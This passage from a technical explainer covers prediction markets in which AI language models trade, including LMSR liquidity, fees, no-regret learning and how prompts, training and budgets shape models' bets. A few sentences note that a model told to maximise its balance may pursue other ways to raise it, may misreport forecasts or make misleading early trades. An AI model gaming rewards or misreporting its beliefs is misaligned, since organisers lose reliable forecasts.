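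An organiser can prevent some models from trading more boldly than others by asking each model only for a probability and having a program trade for it, with the same risk tolerance for every model. But if the models' probabilities stay fixed, the organiser can put them straight into the formula without running a market. The formula gives an average, so it cannot combine separate pieces of evidence into a stronger forecast. In the earlier example of the news and the trial registry, the price would stay below 0.80, although the combined evidence justified 0.94. A market improves on the formula only if models learn from the price, or if those with better evidence stake more.

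### How liquidity divides the forecast error

A small b reduces the influence of the opening price but makes the price less stable. Suppose the same three models take turns in the order given above. With b = 10, the price after each of the first six trades is 0.67, 0.61, 0.77, 0.69, 0.63 and 0.75. With b = 100, it is 0.57, 0.58, 0.66, 0.63, 0.62 and 0.63. After six trades, the price has almost settled with b = 100, but with b = 10 it still depends heavily on who traded last.

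*A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Rogers and colleagues, 2017) separates these effects by splitting the gap between the true probability and the current price into three parts. The table applies the paper's formula to this example after six trades, assuming a true probability of 0.70.

| Part of the error | Definition | b = 10 | b = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling error | True probability minus the price the models would reach by trading only with each other | −0.007 | −0.007 |
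| Market-maker bias | That price minus the price at which trading with the market maker stops | 0.012 | 0.078 |
| Convergence error | The price at which trading stops minus the current price | −0.057 | −0.003 |
| Total | | −0.052 | 0.068 |

The liquidity parameter has no effect on sampling error, which comes from the models' beliefs. Dudík and colleagues show that this error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of traders, if the traders' errors are independent and average zero. They do not analyse correlated errors, which are likely among models trained on similar text.

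For exponential-utility traders, market-maker bias provably grows in proportion to b when b is small. Convergence error shrinks by a roughly constant factor with each trade, and faster when b is larger. In a simulated market with ten traders and five outcomes, averaged over twenty random orders of trading, a larger b gave more accurate prices after few trades, and a smaller b did better as the number of trades grew.

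Their results suggest setting b in proportion to the traders' combined risk tolerance, which keeps the bias about the same as traders join or leave. In the three-model example, the combined tolerance is 150, so limiting the opening price to a tenth of the weight requires a b of about 17. If funding the research requires a b of 378, the organiser has to raise the models' risk tolerance or pay for the research another way. The amount the models can stake also depends on what they won or lost on earlier questions.

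Dudík and colleagues also compare a single LMSR with a separate yes/no LMSR for each outcome. When the two designs have the same small bias and the traders are equally cautious, neither needs more than about twice as many trades as the other to reach a given accuracy. But the separate markets can lose much more. With ten outcomes, a single LMSR with b = 100 can lose 230, while separate markets with the same bias can lose at least 347. The comparison assumes that each trader's beliefs are consistent across outcomes, but a language model's may not be.

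### Liquidity that grows with trade

The organiser may not know in advance how much the models will trade. *An Axiomatic Characterization of Adaptive-Liquidity Market Makers* (Li and Vaughan, 2013) describes an election market in which traders have bought 100 contracts on the Democrat and none on the Republican. An LMSR would quote the same price if they had bought 10,100 and 10,000, and a trade of the same size would move the price equally in both cases, although the second market has had far more trading.

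In 2010, Othman, Pennock, Reeves and Sandholm proposed replacing the fixed b with a small constant k times the total number of contracts sold. Suppose k = 0.03 and the program starts as if it had sold 100 of each of two contracts, so b begins at 6. If the models buy until the count reaches 10,000 of each, b rises to 600. The worst-case loss stays at 4.2, compared with 416 for an LMSR with b fixed at 600.

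The traders pay for the extra liquidity. When equal numbers of the two contracts have been sold, each costs 0.521, so a pair costs 1.042 and pays 1. Models could make a sure profit by selling pairs, so the rule only lets them buy. A model that wants to bet against approval buys the refusal contract. A model that gives approval a probability between 0.479 and 0.521 has no reason to buy either contract, so it doesn't reveal its belief.

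Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. According to *Automated Market Makers for Decentralized Finance (DeFi)* (2020), Othman and colleagues proved that no market maker can combine path independence, translation invariance and liquidity that grows with trade. They gave up translation invariance, so a pair of contracts costs more than 1 in their market. Li and Vaughan extend the idea to a wider family of buy-only markets and show that in all of them, traders whose beliefs fall within some range have no reason to trade. The designer can narrow that range by accepting less profit. The market maker earns this profit only if there is enough trade and the traders disagree.

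Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues (2014), in *A General Volume-Parameterized Market Making Framework*, prove more generally that a market with at least two contracts cannot have all of five properties if it sets prices only from the history of trades. The properties are a bounded loss, no sure profit for traders, a price that never falls when traders buy, liquidity that grows with trade, and a gap between buying and selling prices that shrinks towards zero. All the designs they compare keep the first two.

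| Design | Property it gives up |
|---|---|
| Fixed cost function, such as the LMSR | Liquidity that grows with trade |
| Li and Vaughan's buy-only markets | A shrinking gap between buying and selling prices |
| Othman and Sandholm's later profit-charging markets | A price that never falls when traders buy |
| Abernethy, Frongillo and colleagues' own "perspective market" | A price that never falls when traders buy |

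The proof assumes the last four properties and constructs trades that make the loss unlimited. Traders first buy so much that the market becomes very liquid and the gap almost closes. They can then buy a bundle of contracts for clearly less than it pays in its best outcome. Because liquidity keeps growing, they can make the bundle as large as they like.

Work on such rules continues. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* (2025) adapts this framework to another pricing rule and achieves growing liquidity without sure profits, but concludes that the design needs more justification. For a market with a few invited models, a fixed b is the better choice. The organiser knows how many models will trade and what budgets they have, so it can test several values of b on settled questions, and every belief remains visible in the price. (Liquidity that changes as evidence arrives is a separate idea,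 relevant to contracts that settle late.)

### Fees and outside funding

A public market can try to recover its subsidy through fees. Gensyn's *Overview of LMSR Market Design for Delphi* (2025) describes such a market, run on a blockchain, where people bet on which AI model will win a machine-learning competition. Each contract pays one token if its model wins. Gensyn chooses the maximum loss it will accept, L, and sets b to L/ln n, where n is the number of competing models.

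The money comes from a shared fund called a vault, which depositors own in proportion to their deposits. Gensyn provided all the money during testing and planned to admit outside depositors later. The vault covers the market maker's losses and collects a fee on each trade. With a fee rate f, a buyer pays (1 + f) times the LMSR cost, and a seller receives (1 − f) times the LMSR proceeds.

Fees cover the worst-case loss, L, once total turnover reaches about L/f, where f is the fee rate. In Gensyn's example, ten models compete, L is 40,000 tokens and the fee is 1 per cent, so fees cover the worst-case loss at a turnover of 4 million tokens. At 8 million, fees bring in 80,000 tokens, and the vault gains at least 40,000.

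The budget of 40,000 implies a b of about 17,372. Moving a price from p to p′ costs the trader b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)). Gensyn estimates this cost as roughly b ln(p′/p), which is instead the trader's profit if the outcome happens. Raising one model's price from 0.10 to 0.20 costs about 2,050 tokens before fees, while Gensyn's formula gives about 12,040. An organiser who relied on Gensyn's formula would overestimate the cost of moving a long shot's price.

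Because one vault backs many markets, Gensyn tracks the vault's value divided by the sum of the loss budgets of all active markets, and aims to keep that ratio above a threshold such as 1. If it falls too low, the system can limit order sizes, stop opening markets or lower b, even in running markets. Lowering b during trading is risky because it can give traders an unearned profit. Suppose a model pays 91.6 to move a price from 0.50 to 0.80 with b = 100. If the program then halves b without adjusting the quantities sold, the price jumps to 0.94 and the model can sell its contracts back for 107.0.

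Public exchanges with many traders can operate without the subsidy. Polymarket began with an automated market maker and later moved to an order book. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) argues that a subsidised market maker is worth its cost only while traders are scarce. Gensyn chose the LMSR because it expected few traders in each competition, and an organiser with five models also has few traders.

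Fees are unlikely to cover the loss in such a small market. To recover a worst-case loss of 262 from a 1 per cent fee, the hospital group would need a turnover of about 26,200, while a typical correction costs about 50. The fee would also discourage the research that the subsidy is meant to attract. With the fee, b would have to rise from 378 to about 494 to cover a research cost of 2 when the price is 0.60 and the model believes 0.65. This would raise the worst-case loss before fees from 262 to 342. The group would do better to charge no fee and budget for the loss as the cost of the forecast.

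## What the link to no-regret learning guarantees

The formula for LMSR prices also sets the weights in a machine learning algorithm called weighted majority. More generally, Chen and Vaughan proved that any cost-function market with a bounded loss and slowly changing prices is also a learning algorithm with a performance guarantee, which follows from the limit on the organiser's loss. They suggest that this link may help explain the markets' forecasting success. The theorem itself does not show that these markets forecast well, because the algorithm learns from trades rather than from the events being forecast.

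### Learning from expert advice

In learning from expert advice, an algorithm has N experts and T rounds. (In this section, T is the number of rounds, not risk tolerance.) An expert can be anything that does well or badly in each round, such as a weather forecaster or a route to work. At the start of each round, the algorithm divides a total weight of 1 among the experts. Each expert then receives a loss between 0 and 1, and the algorithm's loss is the weighted average of theirs. The theory makes no assumptions about where the losses come from, so an opponent who knows the algorithm may choose them.

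Regret is the algorithm's total loss minus the total loss of the best single expert. An algorithm has "no regret" if its regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows.

The obvious method, following the leader, can fail badly. It puts all the weight on the expert with the smallest total loss so far. In an example from Chen and Vaughan, two experts' losses are 0.5 and 0 in the first round, then alternate between 0 and 1 in one round and 1 and 0 in the next. The expert who is ahead therefore always loses 1 in the next round. Over 1,000 rounds, following the leader loses about 999, while the better expert loses 499.5.

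The method fails because a lead of half a point moves all the weight. Weighted majority moves it gradually. If Lᵢ is expert i's total loss so far, its weight is

wᵢ = exp(−ηLᵢ) / (sum over all experts j of exp(−ηLⱼ))

The learning rate η sets how strongly the weights respond to past losses. In the same example, with η = 0.026, the leader's weight never exceeds 0.504, and the regret over 1,000 rounds is about 3.5 instead of 500.

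Weighted majority belongs to a family called follow the regularised leader (FTRL). These algorithms choose the weights that minimise

(sum of wᵢLᵢ) + R(w)/η

The first term favours experts with small past losses. R, the regulariser, is a convex penalty that keeps the weights from changing abruptly. For weighted majority, R is the sum of wᵢ ln wᵢ, which is lowest when all the weights are equal and rises as they concentrate on a few experts.

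### Turning a market into a learning algorithm

Chen and Vaughan build a learning algorithm out of any cost-function market by simulating trades in it.

1. The program opens a market with one contract for each expert, so the experts take the place of outcomes.
2. Before each round, it uses the current prices as weights. Prices are never negative and sum to 1, so they are valid weights.
3. When the losses arrive, it sells the market maker ε contracts for each unit of loss, where ε is a number that the designer chooses. If expert i has a loss of 0.5, the program sells ε/2 of contract i, which lowers that expert's price and therefore its weight.
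4. After each round, the quantity of contract i is −ε times expert i's total loss, and the new prices are the weights for the next round.

The translation also works in reverse, turning trades in a real market into losses. A sale of approval contracts counts as a loss for the expert "approved". A purchase counts as a loss for "refused", because buying an approval contract has the same effect on prices as selling a refusal contract. In the earlier LMSR example with b = 100, models A, B and C moved the price from 0.50 to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80. With ε = 100, a trade of 100 contracts is a loss of 1.

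| Trade | Loss of "approved" | Loss of "refused" | Weight on "approved" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A buys 84.7 | 0 | 0.847 | 0.70 |
| B sells 44.2 | 0.442 | 0 | 0.60 |
| C buys 98.1 | 0 | 0.981 | 0.80 |

Weighted majority with a learning rate of 1 produces exactly these weights. Its total loss is 1.125 and the better expert, "approved", has a loss of 0.442, so the regret is 0.683.

### Why the organiser's loss limits the regret

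If the organiser had charged each model the price that stood before its trade, instead of letting the price move during the trade, it would have collected 70.3 from the three models instead of 91.6. If the regulator then approved the drug, the organiser would have lost 68.3 instead of 47.0. That loss of 68.3 is ε times the regret. For any series of trades, ε times the regret is the amount that an organiser charging pre-trade prices would lose in its worst outcome.

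The proof therefore has to show that pre-trade prices are not much worse for the organiser than the true charges. Let B be the market's worst-case loss under the true charges. Chen and Vaughan call prices φ-stable if the slopes of all the prices with respect to all the quantities, ignoring signs, never add up to more than φ. A trade of at most ε of each contract can then shift the prices by at most εφ in total. The average shift during the trade is at most half of that, and it applies to at most ε contracts of each kind, so the two ways of charging differ by at most ε²φ/2 per trade. Over T trades,

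ε × regret ≤ B + ε²φT/2

and dividing by ε gives

regret ≤ B/ε + εφT/2

A larger ε shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. The bound is smallest when the two terms are equal, at ε = √(2B/(φT)), where it becomes √(2BφT). This bound grows with the square root of T, so the regret per round approaches zero as T increases.

For the LMSR, B = b ln N and φ = 2/b. Substituting them gives

regret ≤ √(2 × b ln N × (2/b) × T) = 2√(T ln N)

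which is the standard bound for weighted majority. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds it is about 96, or just under 0.1 per round. The liquidity parameter b cancels because doubling b doubles the organiser's possible loss and halves the speed at which prices move. The best ε doubles as well, so the algorithm's weights don't change.

The second term in the bound exists only because the algorithm keeps its weights fixed during a round. *Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* compares the market with a version of FTRL that adjusts its weights continuously. That version's regret has no price-movement term, and its bound matches the market's worst-case loss.

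The same term could arise in practice if an organiser kept the interface simple by quoting a fixed price for each order of up to ten contracts of each kind, and updating the price afterwards. With ten outcomes and b = 208, a normal LMSR can lose at most 480, however many trades there are. With fixed quotes, the bound is 960 after 1,000 trades and rises by 0.48 with each further trade.

### The same penalty in both

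For convex cost functions the match with FTRL is exact. As shown earlier, the market's prices are the p that maximises p·q − α(p), where α is the penalty that defines the cost function. In the simulated market, q is −ε times the total losses. The weights therefore maximise −ε × (sum of wᵢLᵢ) − α(w), which is the same as minimising

(sum of wᵢLᵢ) + α(w)/ε

This pricing rule is follow the regularised leader (FTRL) with α as the regulariser. For the logarithmic market scoring rule (LMSR), α is b times the sum of pᵢ ln pᵢ, so the corresponding algorithm is weighted majority. Conversely, Chen and Vaughan show that any FTRL algorithm with a strictly convex, differentiable regulariser corresponds to a market with a proper scoring rule.

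Following the leader also corresponds to a market, one whose cost function has no penalty and equals the largest of the quantities sold. The organiser can never lose money, because it has always collected the most it could owe. But when it has sold equal numbers of both contracts, it charges 1 for a contract that pays at most 1, and pays nothing for a contract that it buys. A model that believes approval has a probability of 0.7 therefore has no reason to trade. The subsidy makes prices move gradually, which a model needs in order to profit from correcting them.

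Adding random noise to each expert's total before picking the leader also stops the leader from taking all the weight. Melo (2022), in *Learning in Random Utility Models via Online Decision Problems*, connects this idea to economists' models of choice, in which a person picks the option with the highest value after a random shock. The probability of picking each option serves as its weight. Melo proves that a large class of these models has no regret, is equivalent to FTRL, and corresponds to a large class of prediction markets. One common form of noise gives the LMSR's prices.

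The noise can also be correlated between similar options, which might suit a market on when the drug will be approved. In an LMSR, buying the second-quarter contract lowers all the other prices by the same proportion. With correlated noise for the four quarters, the same purchase would lower the other quarters' prices by a larger proportion than the price of "no approval this year". That makes sense if most news about timing is little evidence of whether the drug will be approved at all.

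The quadratic rule corresponds to online gradient descent, another standard algorithm. Chen and Vaughan give it a regret bound of N√T, which is 316 for ten outcomes and 1,000 rounds. Their value of φ is loose, and summing the slopes of the quadratic prices exactly gives φ = (N − 1)/b and a bound of 127, still above the LMSR's 96. The gap widens with more outcomes. With 1,000 outcomes and the same number of rounds, the LMSR's bound is 166, while the quadratic rule's exceeds 1,000, the largest possible regret, and so guarantees nothing.

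### Liquidity as a learning rate

In the LMSR's algorithm, the learning rate is η = ε/b, so a market with a larger b learns more slowly from each contract traded. The regret bound involves the same trade-off that the organiser faced when setting the subsidy. A weak penalty lets the weights swing from round to round, while a strong one keeps them from concentrating on the experts that have done best.

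This gives the organiser another way to think about b. If each trade reflects solid evidence, as when five capable models each trade after doing research, a high learning rate makes sense. If many traders make independent errors, a low rate averages the errors out. But the organiser can't use the regret formula to choose b, because the formula balances the organiser's loss against the cost of fixed quotes, and a normal LMSR doesn't have the second cost.

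### What the theorem leaves out

The experts in Chen and Vaughan's theorem are the possible outcomes, not the AI models that trade. The "best expert" is the outcome whose contract the models bought most heavily, after subtracting sales. Low regret means that prices closely followed the models' net purchases, whether or not those purchases were wise.

The regret calculation does not use the actual outcome. If the regulator refuses the drug, the regret from the three trades is still 0.683 and the best expert is still "approved". If all five models buy approval contracts because they rely on the same mistaken source, the price will move towards 1 with low regret.

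The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the price will be as accurate as the best model. An organiser who wants that can apply weighted majority directly, with the models as experts and their Brier penalties as losses. Because the Brier penalty is convex, the penalty for the weighted average forecast is never more than the weighted average of the models' penalties. With five models and 1,000 questions, the combined forecast's total penalty would exceed the best model's by at most 2√(1,000 ln 5), or about 80. Methods designed for a particular scoring rule have much smaller bounds. Unlike a market on one question, this procedure needs a series of settled questions. A model with access to the weighting rule may also have a reason to misreport.

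A market can approach the same result if the models keep their winnings from one question to the next. Cotton notes that when every trader maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth, wealth acts as a weight that grows with forecasting success.

Low regret also does not make a model honest. The bound holds for every series of trades, including trades by models trying to mislead, so it cannot depend on honesty or produce it. The incentive to trade honestly comes from the scoring rule that the penalty α also defines, and it applies only to a myopic model that meets the conditions listed earlier.

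### Prices when traders arrive at random

Connecting the market more closely to traders' beliefs requires assumptions about the traders. Frongillo, Della Penna and Reid (2012), in *Interpreting prediction markets*, assume that each new trader is drawn at random from a fixed population with varying beliefs and wealth. They show that the market then performs stochastic mirror descent, which minimises an average error by taking one small step for each random sample, in this case each trader.

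Their main example uses traders who maximise the expected logarithm of their wealth and who can buy any amount at the current price. At a price π, a trader with wealth W and belief p buys

W(p − π) / (π(1 − π))

approval contracts. With a wealth of 100 and a belief of 0.70, it buys 80 contracts at a price of 0.50. In an LMSR with b = 100, the price then rises to 0.69. With b = 1,000 it rises only to 0.52, so liquidity again acts as the inverse of a learning rate.

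These steps reduce an error equal to the traders' mean wealth multiplied by the Kullback–Leibler divergence of their mean belief from the price. The error is zero when the price equals the mean belief. This formula assumes that wealth and belief are unrelated. If richer traders hold different beliefs from poorer ones, the target price becomes the wealth-weighted mean belief.

The latest price can still be far from that target, since each new trader pulls the price towards its own belief. The standard guarantee for mirror descent applies to the average price over time. Frongillo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Each trader starts with a mild belief that the coin is fair, sees six flips of its own, and bets on the next toss in an LMSR with b = 10. Over 2,000 trades the price keeps swinging, but its running average stays close to the traders'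 mean belief.

They also simulated markets with beliefs from a survey in which people estimated each candidate's chance of winning each American state. They tried nine values of b between 1 and 50 for every state, with 20 runs of 100 trades each. In one state, opinions varied widely around a mean of 0.26. When b was 1, the average price was a much better estimate of that mean than the latest price. When b was 10, the latest price was better only early in trading. In another state, where most people agreed on a probability near 0.9, averaging helped much less.

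An organiser can publish an average price without changing what it pays anyone. In the earlier example of three cautious models trading in turn with b = 10, trading would eventually have stopped at 0.70. The sixth price was 0.75, but the average of the six prices was 0.69. Averaging works less well when news arrives during trading, because the average then includes prices from before the news.

As a further remedy, Frongillo and colleagues suggest raising liquidity in proportion to the square root of the number of trades. Early traders would then move the price quickly, and later ones would refine it.

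Three of their assumptions limit how far this applies to a market among AI models. The first is that the price stays fixed during each purchase. In a real LMSR with b = 100, the price rises as the trader buys, and the trader with wealth 100 would stop at about 0.60 instead of 0.69. The approximation improves as b grows relative to the traders' wealth. The second is a steady supply of random traders, whereas an organiser may have the same five models returning throughout. The third concerns strategy. In an earlier workshop version, Frongillo and colleagues say that the results apply to traders who are myopic or whose pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome.

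Even with those assumptions, the target is the traders' mean belief, which can be wrong. In the coin example, the expected mean belief is 0.586 instead of 0.600, because every trader's prior pulls their estimate slightly towards 0.5. Adding traders doesn't remove that gap. Together, 2,000 traders would have seen 12,000 flips, enough to estimate the coin's bias to within about one percentage point, but averaging their beliefs wastes much of that evidence.

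### Returning traders and a shared objective

*Multi-period Trading Prediction Markets with Connections to Machine Learning* (Hu and Storkey, 2014) analyses markets where the same traders keep returning, so their existing holdings affect what they buy next. Each trader has a risk measure, a number in units of money that is lower for holdings the trader prefers. Adding one unit of certain cash lowers this number by one. Each trader makes the trade that most lowers its risk measure, after accounting for the trade's cost.

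Although each trader looks after only itself, every trade reduces the same total:

C(all contracts sold) + sum of the traders' risk measures, leaving out their cash

A trade that costs a model 10 raises C by 10, and the model makes it only if the contracts lower its risk by more than 10. The total therefore falls by exactly the trader's net benefit. Trading stops only when no trader can lower the total further.

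Hu and Storkey then show that, if the risk measures are convex, reducing this total amounts to searching for the probability distribution with the lowest sum of penalties, one from the market maker and one from each trader. For an LMSR and traders with exponential utility, the price at which trading stops minimises

b × KL(P‖opening price) + sum of τᵢ × KL(P‖belief i)

where P is the candidate distribution and τᵢ is trader i's risk tolerance. The solution is the weighted average of log-odds derived earlier, in which b is the weight on the opening price.

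In the simulation with ten traders, the total settled after about 300 trades, at a price close to the traders' combined belief but slightly nearer 0.5. With 100 traders, the price was still moving after 500 trades, but its running average had quickly settled near the combined belief. This result and the mirror-descent result both support using the average price when many traders disagree.

The two models of trading combine beliefs differently. If half the traders believe 0.50 and half believe 0.99, with equal wealth and risk tolerance, the model with random arrivals gives a mean of 0.745. The model with returning traders who have exponential utility gives about 0.91 if b is small. Neither figure is right in general, because the correct combination depends on how much the traders' evidence overlaps. Both analyses hold beliefs fixed, so no trader learns from the price.

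### New designs from learning algorithms

Designers have also used the link to price contracts in new ways. Chen and Vaughan describe earlier work that used a learning algorithm for rankings to approximate LMSR prices for bets on the order of finish.

*Smooth Quadratic Prediction Markets* starts from gradient descent. Its market maker charges the current price for each contract plus a fee that grows with the square of the order. For any series of trades, it never loses more than the matching cost-function market. But the incentive is weaker, because a model's most profitable trade is one step of gradient descent, which moves the price only part of the way to its belief. In a market based on the LMSR with b = 100, a model whose belief is 0.70 would move a price of 0.50 to 0.60. Two more models with the same belief would move it to 0.65 and then 0.67. The price does converge on a belief that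 successive traders share, but a model that sees 0.60 cannot tell whether the last trader's belief was 0.60 or 0.70, which is a serious drawback when there are only a few models and each trades a few times.

*Adaptive Liquidity in Prediction Markets via Online Learning* (Nueve, Frongillo and colleagues, 2026) uses a learning algorithm to set the market's liquidity. The experts are cost functions with different liquidity levels, and a weighted mixture of them sets the prices. After each trade, the algorithm scores every level on how much the trade would have moved the price and how much the organiser could now lose, then shifts weight towards the levels with better scores. Under certain conditions on the trading, its regret against the best sequence of levels that switches a limited number of times grows no faster than √(T log T).

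A change in liquidity can create unearned profits. To prevent this, Nueve and colleagues charge a fee that covers any fall in the mixed cost function, and the organiser's total loss stays bounded. In their simulation with two LMSR markets, liquidity fell during long runs of trades in one direction and rose when small trades cancelled out.

The guarantee covers price movement and how much the organiser can lose, but not the accuracy of the forecast. A long run of purchases may mean that several models have found the same good evidence or that they share the same error, and the market maker responds the same way in both cases. The fee can also make very small trades unprofitable, so a model that would correct the price only slightly may not trade.

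## Giving the models budgets and rewards

The results so far assume that each model picks the trade with the highest expected profit. People do this, roughly, because they can spend the money. A language model cannot spend it, so its account balance affects its trades only if somebody links the two. There are four ways to do that.

- The organiser can tell the model in its prompt to make as much money as possible. This costs nothing, but the model may not comply, and a model that does comply may look for other ways to raise its balance.
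- The developer can train the model on its profits or scores, so that answers like the ones that earned more become more likely. This rewards honesty only if the training method preserves the proper scoring rule.
- The organiser can carry each model's budget from one question to the next. A model that loses money then loses influence over the price, even if it never tried to make a profit.
- The organiser can pay the model's owner, who can choose the model, the prompt and the betting program with profit in mind. The theory then applies to the owner, whose other interests matter too.

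An organiser who rents models from several developers usually controls only the prompt and the budget.

### Telling a model to make money

Todasco (2025), in *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy*, ran a small pilot in which six language models answered 100 questions in mathematics and logic, and three others predicted whether each answer would be right. In the control runs, Todasco asked the predictors to be accurate. In the incentive runs, they were told they were expert gamblers, given 1,000,000 units of a fictional currency and instructed to maximise their balance. They staked between 1 and 100,000 units on each prediction, at even odds.

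Predictions were right 81.5 per cent of the time in the incentive runs and 79.1 per cent in the control runs. With nine runs of each kind, that gap could be chance (p = 0.089). Accuracy varied more with the size of the stake, from 74 per cent for stakes of up to 1,000 to 99 per cent (168 of 170) for stakes of 40,000 or more.

The payment rule does not explain this pattern. At even odds, a predictor maximizing its expected balance would stake the maximum on its surest predictions until its money ran out. Instead, the predictors placed 2,249 bets of between 1,001 and 10,000, only 76 per cent of which were right, and staked well below the limit on most of their surer bets. Their stakes revealed their confidence because the predictors did not follow the incentive closely. The prompt seems to have made them bet as a cautious person would, which is useful but does not guarantee honesty.

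In three of the nine incentive runs, the predictor staked about 0.2 per cent more than it had, so the organiser's program should enforce the budget.

### Training a model on its scores

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions, using the negative of the Brier penalty as the reward. One of their methods was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. In its standard form, GRPO also divides each answer's advantage (its reward minus the group's average) by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

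Dividing by the spread means the scoring rule is no longer proper. Suppose the right probability is 0.9 and the model samples two answers, 0.9 and 1. The answer of 1 scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't. The honest answer of 0.9 therefore scores better on average, because 0.1 × 0.19 is more than 0.9 × 0.01. Dividing by the spread makes the two differences equal in size. The answer of 1 then scores better on average, because the event happens nine times in ten, so training favours exaggerated forecasts.

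The experiment showed the same effect. With the division and no other safeguards, 39.3 per cent of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the range, and many were exactly 0 or 1. Without the division, 7.9 per cent were in those two tenths. If a developer says it trained a model "with a proper scoring rule", the organiser should ask whether the training included this division.

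Even when the training method preserves the incentive, the choice of scoring rule affects the result. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a separate version of GPT-OSS-120B with each of five proper scoring rules and tested each version on 965 new questions. They left out the division. They also left out the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, because that penalty would reward a compromise between the best forecast and the original model's forecast. Calibration error in the table is the average gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened.

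| Training reward | Brier penalty | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 |
| Beta(2,8), most sensitive at low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 |
| Beta(8,8), most sensitive near 0.5 | 0.173 | 0.095 |

All five rules reward the true probability most, but they differ in how much they penalise a given error. Beta(8,8) scores forecasts of 0.02 and 0.10 almost the same, so training does little to correct errors in that range. The table comes from one training run per rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

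A developer could also train a model directly on its profit in an LMSR. For a single trade, this is equivalent to training on the logarithmic score. Every sampled answer starts from the same price, so that price's score cancels when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Training on profit over many trades is riskier, because it also rewards misleading early trades that increase later profits.

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, isolated this problem with arithmetic questions whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, Levy randomly replaced each answer with 100 or 0, so that an answer of 70 had a 70% chance of becoming 100. A small model trained on these replacements had results closer to those from training on the real answers in one run, but closer to those from rewarding only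 the correct format in another run with different random draws.

Levy therefore trained on current Polymarket prices instead of outcomes. A model with 1.5 billion parameters then matched those prices better than the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But this reward trains a model to reproduce what traders already believe, which adds no new information to a market.

### Why the last trader can decide the price

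Even if the incentives work and every model trades honestly, the price may not combine their beliefs. In the earlier LMSR example, the market closed at model C's belief because model C traded last, so the organiser paid for a market that produced only one model's forecast. *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* points out that the closing price always matches the last trader's belief when traders are risk neutral, have enough money and don't update their beliefs from the price.

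Relaxing any of those three conditions gives earlier traders some weight. Cautious traders stop trading before the price reaches the probability they believe, which leads to the weighted average of log-odds derived above. Earlier traders also keep some weight if later traders learn from the price or have limited budgets.

Models can learn well from the price when each one knows how much evidence the price reflects. Suppose the contract pays the fraction of patients who respond to a drug, and each model has data on a separate sample of 50 patients. The response rates in the samples are 0.70, 0.60 and 0.80, and the models treat the opening price of 0.50 as one more sample of 50. The first model averages 0.50 and 0.70 and moves the price to 0.60. The second gives the price twice the weight of its own sample and leaves the price at 0.60. The third gives the price three times the weight of its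 own sample and moves the price to 0.65, which is the average of all four figures.

To do this, the third model has to know that two others have traded, so *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* recommends publishing the number of trades. The model also has to know that the samples are the same size and do not overlap. Models that have read the same news articles would count the same evidence several times.

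A budget limits how far one model can move the price. In the same example, model A stopped at 0.59 when it had only 20 to spend. If models B and C also have 20 each, B moves the price to its belief of 0.60, and C, whose belief is 0.80, runs out of money at 0.67. The closing price now reflects more than model C's belief, but how much each belief counts depends on the budgets and the order of trading, not on which model has the best evidence.

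*Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Devanur, Dudík and colleagues, 2015) shows that budgets add up in an LMSR. Two traders with the same belief and budgets of 10 each move the price exactly as far as one trader with 20. The quadratic rule does not have this property under the same conditions. The organiser can therefore choose b based on the total budget behind each belief. Additivity also means that five copies of one model, each with its own budget, have the same influence as one trader with five times that budget.

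*Multi-outcome and Multidimensional Market Scoring Rules* (2012) shows that with more than two outcomes, a tight budget can also lead traders with different beliefs to make exactly the same trade. Even someone who knows the budget then can't work out a trader's belief from the trade.

Some organisers prefer to give trading programs enough money to last the whole market. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, did this in LMSR markets on whether scientific findings would replicate. They gave each program $500 and each human participant $25, then tuned the liquidity to balance the two groups. They kept separate accounts for each market, so a program's success on one question did not increase its influence on the next.

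### Letting past profits set the weights

If budgets carry over, the models' records can set their weights. This works best with Kelly betting, a rule from 1956 for choosing how much to stake. A Kelly bettor maximises the expected logarithm of its wealth. If it believes that approval has probability p and the price is π, it stakes this fraction of its wealth on approval:

(p − π) / (1 − π)

If a model's belief p is below the price π, it stakes a fraction (π − p)/π of its wealth on refusal. With a belief of 0.80 and a price of 0.60, it stakes half its wealth against refusal.

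In *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) analyse a market in which everyone bets this way. An auctioneer, rather than a market maker, finds the one price at which all the bets match, and each trader ignores its own effect on that price. The traders' orders then follow the formula given earlier for random arrivals, and they add up to zero only when π is the wealth-weighted average of their beliefs.

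The table follows two models that start with 100 each and bet on two drugs, both of which the regulator approves.

| Drug | Model | Wealth | Belief | Price | Stake | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 100.0 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 50.0 on approval | 133.3 |
| First | B | 100.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 33.3 on refusal | 66.7 |
| Second | A | 133.3 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 66.7 on approval | 150.0 |
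| Second | B | 66.7 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 16.7 on refusal | 50.0 |

On the first drug, the price is the plain average of the two beliefs. By the second drug, model A has two thirds of the money, so the price is 0.80 instead of 0.75. After each outcome, each model's wealth is multiplied by the probability it gave to that outcome, divided by the market's probability for it. This is Bayes' rule, with each model's share of the wealth acting as the probability that it is the right model to trust.

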